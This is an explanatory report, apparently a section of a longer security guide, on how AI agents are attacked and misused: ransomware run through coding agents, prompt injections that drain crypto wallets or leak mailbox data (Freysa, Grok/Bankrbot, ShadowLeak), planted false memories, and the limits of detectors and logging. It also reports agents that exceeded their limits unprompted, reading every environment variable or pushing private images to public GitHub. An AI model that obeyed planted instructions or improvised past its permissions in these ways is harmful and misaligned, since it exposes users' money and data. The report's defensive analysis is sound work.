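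Aurora got the agent to cooperate by telling it the attacks were a test, according to Meduza's *Russian-speaking hackers breached seven companies by tricking the AI agent in Cursor* (2026). Markovic's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) explains that the agents then moved through victims' networks towards the administrator accounts that control a company's computers.

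The criminals used their own agents to save labour, so banning Cursor from its offices would not have helped a victim. Better protection of passwords and fewer accounts with wide access would have helped. JadePuffer's operator also used AI to save labour, but entered through a tool that the victim of the first break-in would have used to build AI applications. That entry point makes JadePuffer relevant to the risks of running such applications, whereas Aurora has little bearing on them.

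Ransomware could technically reach a company through prompt injection, since Rehberger's web page got an agent to download and run a malicious program. But neither JadePuffer nor Aurora began that way. JadePuffer's operator used a software flaw, and Aurora started with credentials or existing access. A real attacker did try to install malware through prompt injection, using the planted instruction file, but Forever Security says the attempt was blocked. Whoever took over Cline's package could have put ransomware in it, but installed a legitimate program instead.

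### Running up the model bill

An attacker can also make an AI application unavailable by spending its budget. Companies usually pay for a commercial model by the token, for both the text it reads and the text it writes. An agent normally sends the whole context window again on every pass. If the context starts at *c* tokens and each tool result adds *r*, the total input over *n* passes is

*nc* + *r* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

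The second term grows with the square of the number of passes, so a long job costs far more than several short ones.

Suppose the shop's supplier charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. These prices are invented. The context starts at 5,000 tokens, each pass adds 1,000, and the model writes 200 tokens per pass. The email about the broken lamp takes four passes. Another email, which lists dozens of order numbers and asks the assistant to check each one separately, takes 50 passes.

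| Passes per email | Input tokens | Cost per email | Cost of 10,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the lamp) | 26,000 | $0.09 | $900 |
| 8 | 68,000 | $0.23 | $2,280 |
| 50 (the list of orders) | 1,475,000 | $4.58 | $45,750 |

The long email costs about 51 times as much as the one about the lamp, though it needs only 12.5 times as many passes. Sending it costs the attacker almost nothing. It doesn't have to contain a prompt injection, because a wholesale customer might honestly make the same request. Many suppliers charge less for text they have recently processed, which would reduce the bill. An agent that can start other agents could make the bill much larger.

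The shop could stop the assistant after eight passes and hand longer cases to an employee. Even then, 10,000 hostile emails would cost $2,280. A daily spending limit of $500 would cap the shop's daily loss, but about 2,200 such emails would use it up, and the assistant would stop answering genuine customers. The shop therefore also needs limits on each sender and a plan for handling email when the assistant is off. Sender limits are only partly effective because an attacker can easily create new addresses.

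### Stealing access to a model

A thief can also spend the shop's money by stealing the credential its software uses to call the model, without sending the shop any email. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. The thief can use the model or sell access to it, and the supplier bills the shop. At the invented prices, sending a million tokens a minute would cost $4,320 a day for input alone.

Stealing model credentials is a conventional attack, and these credentials were among the first things JadePuffer's agent looked for. Clark notes that a criminal who runs an attacking agent on stolen access pays almost nothing. The criminal could therefore use a credential stolen from one company to run a ransomware attack on another.

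The eight-pass limit would not help here, because the thief's requests go straight to the supplier, bypassing the shop's code. The assistant's own records would show nothing unusual, so the shop would have to notice the rising charges on its account with the supplier, where it can also set a spending limit. Giving each application its own credential makes the source of the charges easier to find and lets the shop cancel a stolen credential without shutting down its other AI applications.

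## How is fraud committed through AI applications?

Fraud here means getting a system to approve something it should refuse. The shop already faced several kinds before it had an assistant. A criminal uses a stolen card number to make a purchase, and the bank approves it. Someone replaces the account number on a real supplier's invoice with their own, and the bookkeeper pays it as an ordinary bill. A caller posing as the managing director persuades an employee to make an urgent transfer.

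With an AI application, a criminal can also deceive the model. For example, a shop's AI assistant might decide whether a customer's lamp was really broken and then issue the refund itself. Dishonest customers deceive human clerks too, but a clerk who has heard nine stories about the same lamp becomes wary, while an assistant that keeps no record between emails assesses each story without reference to the others.

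### Talking an agent into paying

In the best-known early case, a game that began on 22 November 2024, the makers of an AI agent called Freysa put it in charge of a pot of cryptocurrency and charged the public to send it messages trying to get it to pay out. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* reports that the first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78% more, and 70% of the fees went into the pot. Willison's *0xfreysa/agent* reports that by the end, 195 people had sent 482 messages and the price had reached $444.36 per message.

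The winner told the AI agent Freysa that its function for approving outgoing payments was for receiving money, then offered a $100 donation. Freysa called the function to accept the donation and so paid out the whole pot of $47,316. A language model relies only on text to determine what a function does, and in this case the winner's message replaced the developers' description.

Freysa is weak evidence about crime, because its rules invited the attack and anyone could read its instructions and source code beforehand. Contest entries are more useful as test material. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a contest against an AI-run bank that offered $6,500 in prizes and drew 4,371 attempts between March and August 2026. The organisers then replayed the attempts on 14 models, with and without a separate program that checks each payment. They counted an attempt as successful only if money moved to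 a recipient that the bank's policy did not permit.

On 4 May 2026, an attacker used Grok to steal cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to it. Bankrbot, a program that moves cryptocurrency when people ask it to on X, sets up a wallet for every X account that deals with it, including Grok's. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that the attacker posted a payment request in Morse code. Grok translated it in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, and Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner. It sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens, worth between $150,000 and $200,000 according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). The attacker's post has since disappeared, so its exact wording is unconfirmed.

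Neither Grok nor Bankr did anything unusual by itself. Chatbots often translate text, and letting whoever controls an X account control its wallet makes sense unless the account belongs to a chatbot that repeats what strangers ask it to. Bankr's developer had foreseen the problem, and an earlier version of the bot ignored all replies from Grok, but the latest rewrite left out that block. The developer later said that 80% of the money had come back. Other victims can't count on that, because nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer.

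Bankrbot obeyed the reply because it came from Grok's real account. A hijacked assistant can deceive people in the same way. When an email asks the shop's bookkeeper to change a supplier's bank details, the bookkeeper may check the sender's address, and the mail system checks that the message came from the domain it names. Both checks pass if the message comes from a colleague's account. Criminals already steal mailbox passwords to do this, but with an assistant they may need only hostile text, as in the IdentityMesh attack through a victim's Gmail. It is safer for the bookkeeper to phone the supplier, using a number from an old invoice.

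Other attackers plant instructions for any agent that finds them. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. These pages show that attackers have tried this, but not that anyone lost money. An attacker can also profit from a trading agent without receiving a payment from it. *SoK* notes that false market data or news can lead an agent to make a trade that benefits the attacker.

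Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* retells an unconfirmed story about a small UK business, posted on Reddit in February 2026. A customer reportedly spent an hour getting the business's chatbot to offer ever larger discounts, until it reached 80% and made up a coupon code. The checkout rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order. The owner could still refuse the discount because the chatbot could not apply what it had offered.

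Newer models resist many of the cruder tricks. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes a small test in which Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model each carried out ten cryptocurrency wallet tasks, six of which contained a planted deception.

| Deception | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice with a false payment address | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Promotion for a fake trading pool | Ignored it | Ignored it |
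| False fee added to a price quote | Traded without paying it | Declined the whole task |
| Offer of free tokens that would empty the wallet | Declined | Tried to comply, but a safety filter stopped it |
| Request to hand over ownership | Declined | Tried to comply, but a safety filter stopped it |
| Fake service for moving tokens between blockchains | Proposed a deposit | Proposed a deposit |

The researchers had told both agents that they were on a test network, which may have made them more cautious than usual. The deception that fooled both models was in the technical documentation, where an agent would normally look for the right address. A fixed list of approved destinations stopped the deposit.

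### False records of payees, prices and approvals

Someone who alters an invoice can commit fraud without persuading anyone, because the bookkeeper pays whatever the record shows. AI applications have more records that a stranger might be able to change. A false note in an assistant's memory or document store could change a manufacturer's bank account details, list a $60 lamp at $6, or state that the manager has already approved a refund.

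*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested fraud against agents built with ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency. These agents managed more than $25 million in total. The researchers first used a reply on X to ask one agent for a small transfer, and it sent them real money. The researchers could prevent this by marking text from X as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it.

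Marking did not help against a false memory. ElizaOS kept a single conversation history for all its users on every platform. On the chat service Discord, the researchers posted a message containing an invented conversation, formatted like the agent's own records, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. When a different user later asked the agent on X to make a transfer, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address. The agent was also more likely to accept a stranger's request if it resembled a real payment the agent's owner had recently made.

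Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark of 135 tasks, such as transferring tokens or voting on a proposal, with 564 planted instructions. They tested four models, the newest being Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They placed the same instructions either in data that a tool returned or in what looked like the agent's memory of earlier work. Against the strongest model, the instructions in tool data almost never worked, but those in memory worked 55.1% of the time. Some of the false memories included a claim that the user had already approved the action. Telling the agents to ask for confirmation before any financial transaction gave only limited protection against them.

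The researchers gave the instructions in tool data a more persuasive introduction, so the wording of the attacks does not explain the gap. However, they put the false memories directly into the model's input, so the 55.1% does not reflect how hard it is to get them there. The models are also old, although in 2026 Zhang and colleagues used emails to plant false memories in agents running much newer ones.

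Patlan and colleagues also trained a small open-weight model on examples of such attacks. On a simpler set of 31 tasks, the success rate of 121 false memories fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, but the training and the test used the same kind of attack.

For payments, the shop has the simpler option of using an ordinary accounts system, where approvals and suppliers' bank accounts are protected fields and only a manager's login can set an approval. The assistant can look up both each time, so that nothing in its memory determines where money goes.

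### Shopping agents and dishonest shops

Customers now also have agents that spend money for them. A fake shop once had to deceive a person, who might notice a strange web address or an absurdly low price. If an agent does the shopping, the customer may never see the site.

In August 2025, the security firm Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and told Perplexity's browser, Comet, to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs, Comet treated the shop as suspicious or handed the checkout back to the user. In others, it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. Later that year, Microsoft tested customer agents in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where some sellers cheated. Strong prompt injections redirected every payment by agents running GPT-4o to dishonest sellers, while agents running Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every manipulation tried.

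Two benchmarks from 2026 test agents against subtler tricks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) uses misleading pop-ups and banners, some of which a second model writes to suit the user's goal. In other tests, the site adds items to the cart without notice, so an agent that doesn't check the cart before paying buys items the user didn't ask for.

*CAVEAT* (2026) tests whether an agent buys the product that is best for the user when the shop would prefer to sell something else. The shop may influence the agent without saying anything false, for example by revealing fees late or showing the price next to a much higher reference price. The benchmark can expose an agent that stops searching too early. Shops use much of this salesmanship on people too, and it is fraud only where it gets the agent to approve something its user had ruled out.

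### Proving that the customer authorised the purchase

Revell (2026) reports in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* that a group of global banks fears these agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. When software makes a purchase, the bank needs to know whether the software is the customer's agent or a thief's program using a stolen card, and what the customer asked the agent to buy. Payment companies are building systems to check both. Visa (2026) lists agent identity, structured payment instructions and checks on the merchant among the parts of a payment system that must change. FStech's *Banks, bots and buying* reports that Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in 2025 for secure communication between agents and merchants.

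American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes a fuller system. Suppose a customer wants a brass lamp for less than $80. She must use an agent that American Express has registered, and she links her card to it. She then approves a record of what she wants to buy, and the agent sends it to American Express. The agent pays with a substitute for her card number that American Express issues only to verified agents. The company can compare the contents of the cart with the record she approved. In April 2026, it published specifications for three of the system's five parts but was still working on those for registering agents and checking carts.

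If the agent buys a $300 lamp, the record shows that the agent made a mistake. But if a fake shop advertises a brass lamp for $60 and never sends it, the purchase matches the customer's request. Proof of authorisation helps against impostor agents and wrong purchases, but a customer cheated by a dishonest seller still needs the ordinary dispute process.

American Express promises to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error, but it may reject claims where the request was subjective, such as for the "best" lamp. The customer must also try to return the item first. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that no other credit card provider offered this protection.

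### Deceiving the models that check payments and identities

Banks used machine learning to detect fraud long before they used language models. A typical fraud model estimates the probability *p* that a payment is fraudulent from details such as the amount, the time and the customer's device. Suppose that approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank *L*, and refusing an honest one costs it *c* in lost business and complaints. Refusal is then the cheaper choice when

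*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

If *c* is $6, the bank should refuse a $60 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 9%, but a $6 payment only when it exceeds 50%. Thieves exploit this by testing stolen cards with small purchases. They can also change the amount, the time or the delivery address to see which payments the bank accepts. These attacks don't need prompt injection, because this kind of model takes numbers and categories as input, not instructions.

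Some newer systems use a language model to review payments, but text can deceive that model too. *Proof-Gated Signing* tested two versions of such a reviewer, and each approved a scripted deposit to the fake service that had fooled both wallet agents.

Criminals can also fool the identity checks used to open accounts remotely. The customer often photographs an identity card and records a short video of their face. One model checks whether the two faces match, and another checks whether a live person is in front of the camera. A criminal can hold up a picture, wear a mask, or feed the app a generated video in place of the camera's.

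In 2023, Hong Kong police described a group that had used eight stolen identity cards to make 90 loan applications and open 54 bank accounts. The group had fooled face-recognition software at least 20 times with deepfakes of the people on the cards. The same year, NIST tested 82 programs designed to detect masks, photographs and similar tricks from images alone. Some caught two or three of the nine kinds of trick, but none caught them all. Image generators and many detectors have improved a great deal since 2023, so neither result measures how often such fraud succeeds today.

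The shop would face a similar problem if it asked the customer for a photograph of the cracked lamp, because she could use an image generator to add a crack to a picture of an undamaged one. A model that detects a crack in the picture has not verified that the lamp itself is cracked.

### Who bears the loss?

The leading rulings concern chatbots that misled honest customers. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after buying a full-price ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*. The tribunal wrote that the chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website", CBS News reports. In Germany, the Higher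 Regional Court of Hamm also held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's misleading statements to consumers, and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026).

A customer who deceives the chatbot has a much weaker claim. Hinojosa argues that courts should apply the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a business is bound if its own conduct led a reasonable customer to rely on its agent. Somebody who spends an hour pushing a chatbot towards an 80% discount can hardly argue that they reasonably relied on the result, so the shop could probably refuse to honour the promise. But if its assistant has already sent the money, the shop bears the loss until it finds the customer and gets the money back.

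The shop is unlikely to recover much from the company that supplies its model. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If the shop pays $200 a month, the cap is $2,400.

Hua and colleagues propose that companies offering AI agents deposit money to back specific promises, such as never paying a merchant outside an approved list. If a record of the agent's actions shows a broken promise, the user automatically receives a fixed payment. Across three benchmarks, their system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% after they changed the agents to keep better records. Its false alarm rate was about 7%. A user who tricks an agent into breaking a promise would also be paid. The researchers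 accept this because they think an agent should keep to its policy whatever its user writes, but the payment would give fraudsters another reason to attack.

The rules are unsettled for people whose own agents make a bad payment. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits consumers' losses from many kinds of unauthorised transfer, but the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a trade group, calls its application to agents' payments uncertain. If a customer gave an agent access to her account, her bank may consider everything the agent does authorised. Aaron Painter, whose company Nametag sells identity verification, told Kiplinger that banks already take this view. In June 2026 the US congressman Bill Foster questioned whether the law was ready for such cases, according to Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

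When scammers trick someone in Britain into making a bank transfer, the victim's payment company and the one that received the money each pay half of the reimbursement, up to a total of £85,000, with limited exceptions. The law firm Freshfields (2026) warns that payment companies could face very large claims if regulators took a similar approach to AI agents, which can authorise payments quickly and in great numbers. In *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, the Payments Association describes liability for agents' purchases as unresolved and expects policy statements from Britain's financial regulator in 2027 or 2028.

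## Why do conventional security tools miss these attacks?

Suppose a stranger's email gets a shop's AI assistant to look up another customer's order and put that customer's address in the reply. The shop's security tools record an email arriving, a database lookup by the assistant's own account, and an email leaving. The same events occur whenever the assistant handles a genuine complaint, so nothing in the records stands out.

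Most security tools look for unusual activity, such as an unfamiliar program or a login from an unexpected country. An attack through an AI application can arrive as ordinary language, act through an authorised account and send data out through a permitted channel. Each of the usual tools still catches something, so it is a slight overstatement to say that "today's guards don't cover it", as Alon Hertz, one of the researchers who found coding agents installing unknown packages, told Schneier on Security.

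### Five tools and what they record

| Tool | What it checks for | What it records when the assistant leaks the address |
|---|---|---|
| Web application firewall | Requests to a website that match known attacks | Nothing, because the attack came by email |
| Endpoint monitoring | Suspicious programs on the company's computers | The assistant's usual program, running as usual |
| Data-loss prevention | Recognisable confidential data leaving the company | A reply containing an address, like many others |
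| Identity logs | Unusual logins | The assistant's account, with its normal permissions |
| Domain allowlist | Traffic to destinations that nobody has approved | Mail leaving through the shop's own mail service |

If the shop added a chat window to its website, the attacker's message would at least pass through the firewall. But firewall rules work best on attacks with a fixed form, such as SQL injection, which has to contain valid SQL. A prompt injection can be written entirely in ordinary English. Firewalls are still useful against conventional flaws. For example, a rule that blocked outside access to Langflow's code-checking function would have stopped JadePuffer's operator at the first step.

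Endpoint monitoring flags programs that look or behave like malware, for example by encrypting hundreds of files in a minute. Coding agents make this harder because they normally read files, run commands and download software. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes malware that checked whether the victim had an AI coding assistant installed, then used the assistant to search the computer for files likely to contain passwords. The victim had deliberately installed the program that searched the files. Monitoring could still have flagged the malicious script that started the assistant, so it helps to record what launched each program as well as the program's name.

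Data-loss prevention tools check outgoing files and messages for recognisable content, such as card numbers or documents marked confidential. Darinor's *How AI Agents Exfiltrate Data* (2026), a commentator's blog post, points out that companies bought these tools to stop people copying files to USB drives or uploading spreadsheets to personal accounts. But an AI agent can read a thousand documents and send out a summary that repeats none of their sentences. Pattern matching does work on passwords and keys with a standard format. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reports that the security company GitGuardian counted about 28.65 million such secrets in public code changes on GitHub in 2025, up 34% on the year before. Changes written with an AI assistant were twice as likely to contain one.

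Images are harder to scan than text. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, reports that programmers' agents had put more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages. The programmers had asked for screenshots so that colleagues could check a change. The agents could not attach images to a private project from the command line, so they uploaded them to a new or existing public one. The images came from over 300 organisations, and some showed customers' billing records. Text scanners could not read the images, and 93% of cases involved an employee's own GitHub account, where the company's security team had no reason to look.

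Identity logs are good at showing that somebody has used a stolen password from an unfamiliar place, but they are less useful when an agent misuses access it really has. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, argues that an agent with trusted access fits NIST's definition of an insider threat, which covers people who use their access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". McDaniel, who works for GitGuardian, also notes that agents can use any credentials they come across in files, logs and open sessions. When they do, the log for the agent's own account covers only part of what it did, and the rest appears under somebody else's name. A sudden jump in the number of records an account reads may still reveal an attack.

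A domain allowlist is probably the best of the five against data theft, because it works even when nobody recognises the attack. EchoLeak and ForcedLeak both got past such lists, but through mistakes that engineers can correct. Approved sites where anyone can publish are a harder problem. The PixelLeak images went to GitHub, for instance, which a software company can hardly block. An allowlist on the company's network also doesn't affect traffic that never crosses that network.

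### ShadowLeak

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. Users can let it read their Gmail as well as the web. In *ShadowLeak*, the security company Radware describes how its researchers used this combined access in 2025 to steal data from a mailbox.

The attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions, which do nothing until the user asks Deep Research to go through the day's messages. In Radware's demonstration, the agent read the hostile email along with a genuine one about a new employee. It took the employee's name and address from the genuine email, added them to a web address on the attacker's server, and opened that address. The final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests.

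EchoLeak sent the stolen data out through the employee's browser, so a company that inspected its web traffic had some chance of noticing. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers sent the data, and Radware says that web gateways, endpoint monitoring and browser policies could not see or intercept it. The company might have a record that ChatGPT had read the mailbox, but this would not look suspicious because the employee had asked it to.

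OpenAI might have helped by limiting which addresses the agent could open. ChatGPT restricted the sites from which it would display images, but Radware found no comparable restriction on the agent, so it could send the data to any address.

The user also saw nothing wrong. Radware's chief technology officer, David Aviv, called the attack "the quintessential zero-click attack". As with EchoLeak, though, the user first had to ask the assistant to do something.

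Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged the flaw and marked it as resolved on 3 September. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports the fix. If criminals had used the same method before the fix, their victims would probably have needed OpenAI's records to find out.

Radware suggests removing hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, but considers this much less effective than monitoring the agent's actions and blocking any that don't fit the user's request. Radware has a commercial interest in this advice, because it was signing up companies to test a product for protecting agents. However, a company that uses another provider's agent can only monitor what the provider lets it see. Before connecting the agent to a mailbox, the company should ask whether the provider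 will give it a record of every tool call, including each web address the agent opens.

### Leaks with no attacker

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the variables set on the computer, which included working passwords, and exposed them. The assistant said it had leaked production passwords and HR tokens after reading entire configuration files over ten sessions. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence by itself, because models can invent such explanations. But security tools had no hostile text, malware or stolen login to find. The assistant got round the missing file by using the kind of ambient authority that Goel describes.

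A feature in Claude Code caused a similar problem. A programmer who approves a command can tell the agent not to ask about it again, and the agent then saves the command, including any password in it, in a settings file. The security firm Apiiro found 2,539 credentials across 1,994 public GitHub projects, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026).

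Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that agents with permission to publish disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated business tasks. Cyberhaven, which sells data-security products, ran the test. The result suggests that a company should not rely on a model to judge what is confidential, but it does not measure how often agents disclose such information in offices, because Cyberhaven chose the tasks.

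### Detectors built for prompt injection

Some companies add a detector made specifically for prompt injection. Another 2026 *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis's catalogue of injection techniques, describes two main kinds. One reads the text from outside the model, as Microsoft's classifier did when it missed the EchoLeak email. The other examines the model's internal activity, for example to check whether it has drifted from its task. The shop could install only the first kind itself, because it rents its model from a supplier and cannot see inside it.

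Neither kind can work from a complete list of attacks. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts of 50 tokens is

(10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰

Damianakis and Psounis argue that successful injections use a fairly small number of strategies, which gives a detector patterns to learn. However, they also found that widely used test sets cover only some of these strategies and under-represent the ones people favoured in a public contest. A detector can therefore score well on the usual tests and do much worse against people who are trying to beat it.

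Attackers can also tailor their attacks to a particular detector. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that these attacks get past published defenses against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

### Attacks split across sessions

A detector that judges each message separately can miss an attack spread over many conversations. Suppose one email asks a shop's AI assistant who handles wholesale orders, another asks when that person is away, and a third asks who covers for her. A real customer might ask any of these questions, but someone who collects enough answers could write a convincing fake email to the shop's bookkeeper.

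In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested whether a language model could connect the pieces of an attack spread across several sessions. He built two sets of 54 scenarios, which included attacks, ordinary harmless traffic, and harmless traffic that resembled an attack. One set hid the attack among other traffic. The other included 12 attacks that software had reworded so that no single session revealed them.

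He compared three arrangements, all with Claude models:

| What the detector reads | Result on the reworded set |
|---|---|
| One session at a time | Lost about half of its detection rate |
| Every message from every session, in order | Lost about half of its detection rate |
| A running selection of up to 50 of the most suspicious fragments | Held up, and led on both sets |

The full log fitted easily into the model's context window, so lack of space does not explain its poor result. The model had every piece of the attack but failed to connect them. Azarafrooz cautions that the benchmark is small, that it covers one family of models, and that he did not refine the prompts. He intends it as a comparison of designs and says it does not predict detection rates on real traffic.

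He also gives a theoretical reason for checking messages as they arrive. Companies usually collect records from all their security tools in one place and search them for connections, but those records describe what has already happened. Let *G* be the attacker's goal, *P* the text sent to the agent, *E* what the agent then does, and *L* the resulting log. If each depends only on the one before it, then

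*I*(*G*; *P*) ≥ *I*(*G*; *E*) ≥ *I*(*G*; *L*)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The log can't reveal more about the goal than the text did.

This is true under his assumption, but real logs often violate it. A log may include the sender's network address, which reveals something about the attacker that the text doesn't. His experiment also shows that more information is not enough, since the detector with 50 fragments did better than the one with everything. The shop has good reason to inspect incoming text, but it should also keep the logs.

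### Ten malicious documents in a million

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a large company's agents read a million documents a day and ten are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it flags 9.9 of the ten malicious documents and 9,999.9 of the 999,990 harmless ones. The probability that a flagged document is malicious is therefore

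9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. If a person needs one minute to check each document, the company needs 21 people working eight-hour days to find ten attacks.

Catching all ten attacks would hardly help, because the work comes from the false alarms. To cut false alarms to ten a day, the company would need a detector that wrongly flags only one in 100,000 harmless documents and still catches nearly every attack.

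Ten in a million is a plausible rate of injections for the open web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 injections, or about ten per million. But the scan could count only the injections it detected, and a company that criminals target may receive far more.

If the shop gets 300 emails a day at the same rate, it will see one attack in about eleven months and three false alarms a day. An employee can easily check three emails a day, but she will have checked about a thousand harmless ones before the first attack arrives, and by then she may not be reading them closely.

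The shop can still use the detector if it limits the harm from false alarms. When the detector flags an email, the shop could turn off the assistant's tools for that email and have an employee answer it. An honest customer whose email is flagged would then wait a little longer for a reply.

The large company could also combine the detector with a check on what the agent does next. Suppose an agent tries to contact an unfamiliar address after only one in a thousand of the harmless documents that the detector flags. If the company investigates only when a flag is followed by such an attempt, its false alarms fall from about 10,000 a day to ten. It would still catch attacks that need to contact an unfamiliar address, but not those that send data through an approved service.

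### Keeping a record of what the agent does

To make such checks, a company needs to log the text that goes into the model, the text that comes out, and every tool call with its result. Using these records, the shop could have caught the leak described at the start of this section with a simple rule. The assistant was answering one customer when it looked up another customer's order. Ordinary code can compare the sender's email address with the one on the order without understanding what either customer wrote. Better still, the shop could run the check before the lookup returns anything, which would prevent the leak.

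Failed tool calls deserve particular attention because agents often improvise after them. The coding assistant read all the computer's variables after it failed to find a file, and the agents in the PixelLeak cases turned to public projects because they could not attach images to private ones. Neither case involved an attacker, but failures can also be signs of an attack. Khan noticed suspicious failures in Cline's nightly job two weeks before the altered package appeared. In two public contests in Damianakis and Psounis' collection, only about 2% of the distinct attacks achieved their aim, so an attacker who works by trial and error may leave dozens of failures for each success. Most failures will have innocent causes, such as a mistyped order number, so a sudden cluster or a new type of failure is more informative than the total number of failures.

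The shop should also record where each piece of text came from, especially text the assistant saves for later. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) examines attacks that plant an instruction at one time and trigger it at another. It shows that filtering prompts cannot block every route by itself, and notes that deleting a hostile email does not remove any memory the email has already planted. If each memory is labeled with its source and date, the shop can find every memory that came from that email. The labels cannot prove which text caused a particular refund, but they give an investigator a much shorter list to examine.

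Some evidence suggests that monitoring works, but most of it comes from security companies and shows them finding problems after the damage was done. StepSecurity quickly detected the altered Cline package, but that did not stop the downloads. The installation that Forever Security says it blocked is a better result, but the company was reporting on its own product.

In a more unusual example, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing bait to popular AI services from July to November 2026, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Each prompt contained unique web addresses and fake credentials that would alert Dragos if anybody tried them. Third parties opened the addresses and used the credentials. Bait avoids much of the base-rate problem because hardly anyone has an honest reason to access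 it. The shop could add an invented customer to its database and raise an alarm whenever the assistant retrieves her record.

Keeping prompts is also risky. Dragos found evidence of compromised AI providers and of marketplace companies that read customers' prompts without authorisation. A company's own records can leak too. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that some of the credentials Apiiro found were in agent conversation transcripts that programmers had stored on GitHub. A complete log of the shop's assistant would contain every customer's complaint, address and order, so it would be nearly as valuable to a thief as the customer database.

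Monitoring employees' use of AI also raises privacy concerns. *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a product that gives employers a single view of their staff's AI tools, prompts and agents. This could help an investigation, but it could also reveal what employees ask chatbots about their health or a difficult manager. Employers can learn a lot about an agent from its tool calls alone, so they could keep the full conversations locked unless there is an incident to investigate.

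Storage is cheap for a business of the shop's size. In the earlier example, the exchange about the lamp came to roughly 8,000 tokens of distinct text. At about four characters per token, 10,000 such emails take up around 330 megabytes. Having a model review them costs more. At the invented price of $3 per million input tokens, reading each email once adds about 2.5 cents to the nine cents it costs to answer. A company with a million documents of that length a day would collect some 12 terabytes a year and pay about $25,000 a day for the review, so it would probably check only a sample or the cases flagged by a simpler rule.

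The shop could limit the privacy risk by removing card numbers before it saves anything and deleting the full text after 90 days. It would then have trouble tracing an attack that relied on a memory planted four months earlier.

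## How often do these attacks happen, and how often do they work?

The shop needs to know roughly how many attacks to expect and what share will succeed so it can decide how much to spend on protecting its assistant. Researchers have measured success rates many times, with results from under 1% to over 90%, but almost nobody has measured how often criminals attempt these attacks.

### Demonstrations, tests and crimes

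A researcher's demonstration proves that an attack worked on a particular product at a particular time. The number of demonstrations depends mainly on how hard researchers are looking. In August 2025, for example, Rehberger published about one report a day on flaws in products such as ChatGPT, Cursor and Devin, according to Willison, though AI products had not suddenly become less safe that month. Most of the 36 kill-chain cases are also demonstrations, so they can't show how common such attacks are.

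Controlled tests repeat attacks under known conditions to measure how often they succeed. *AutoPI* (2026) describes the usual design, which pairs an ordinary task with an attacker's goal. For example, a model might have to summarise a mailbox in which one email contains an instruction to forward a password, and a program then checks whether the model did so. Such tests allow fair comparisons between models that face the same attacks. But the researchers choose the attacks, so the results don't predict how many a real company will face.

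Only attacks by criminals are evidence of what criminals consider worth doing. These attacks become known if the victim notices and reports them, but a company whose data was stolen by the method ShadowLeak demonstrated might see no sign of the theft.

### The incidents behind OWASP's list

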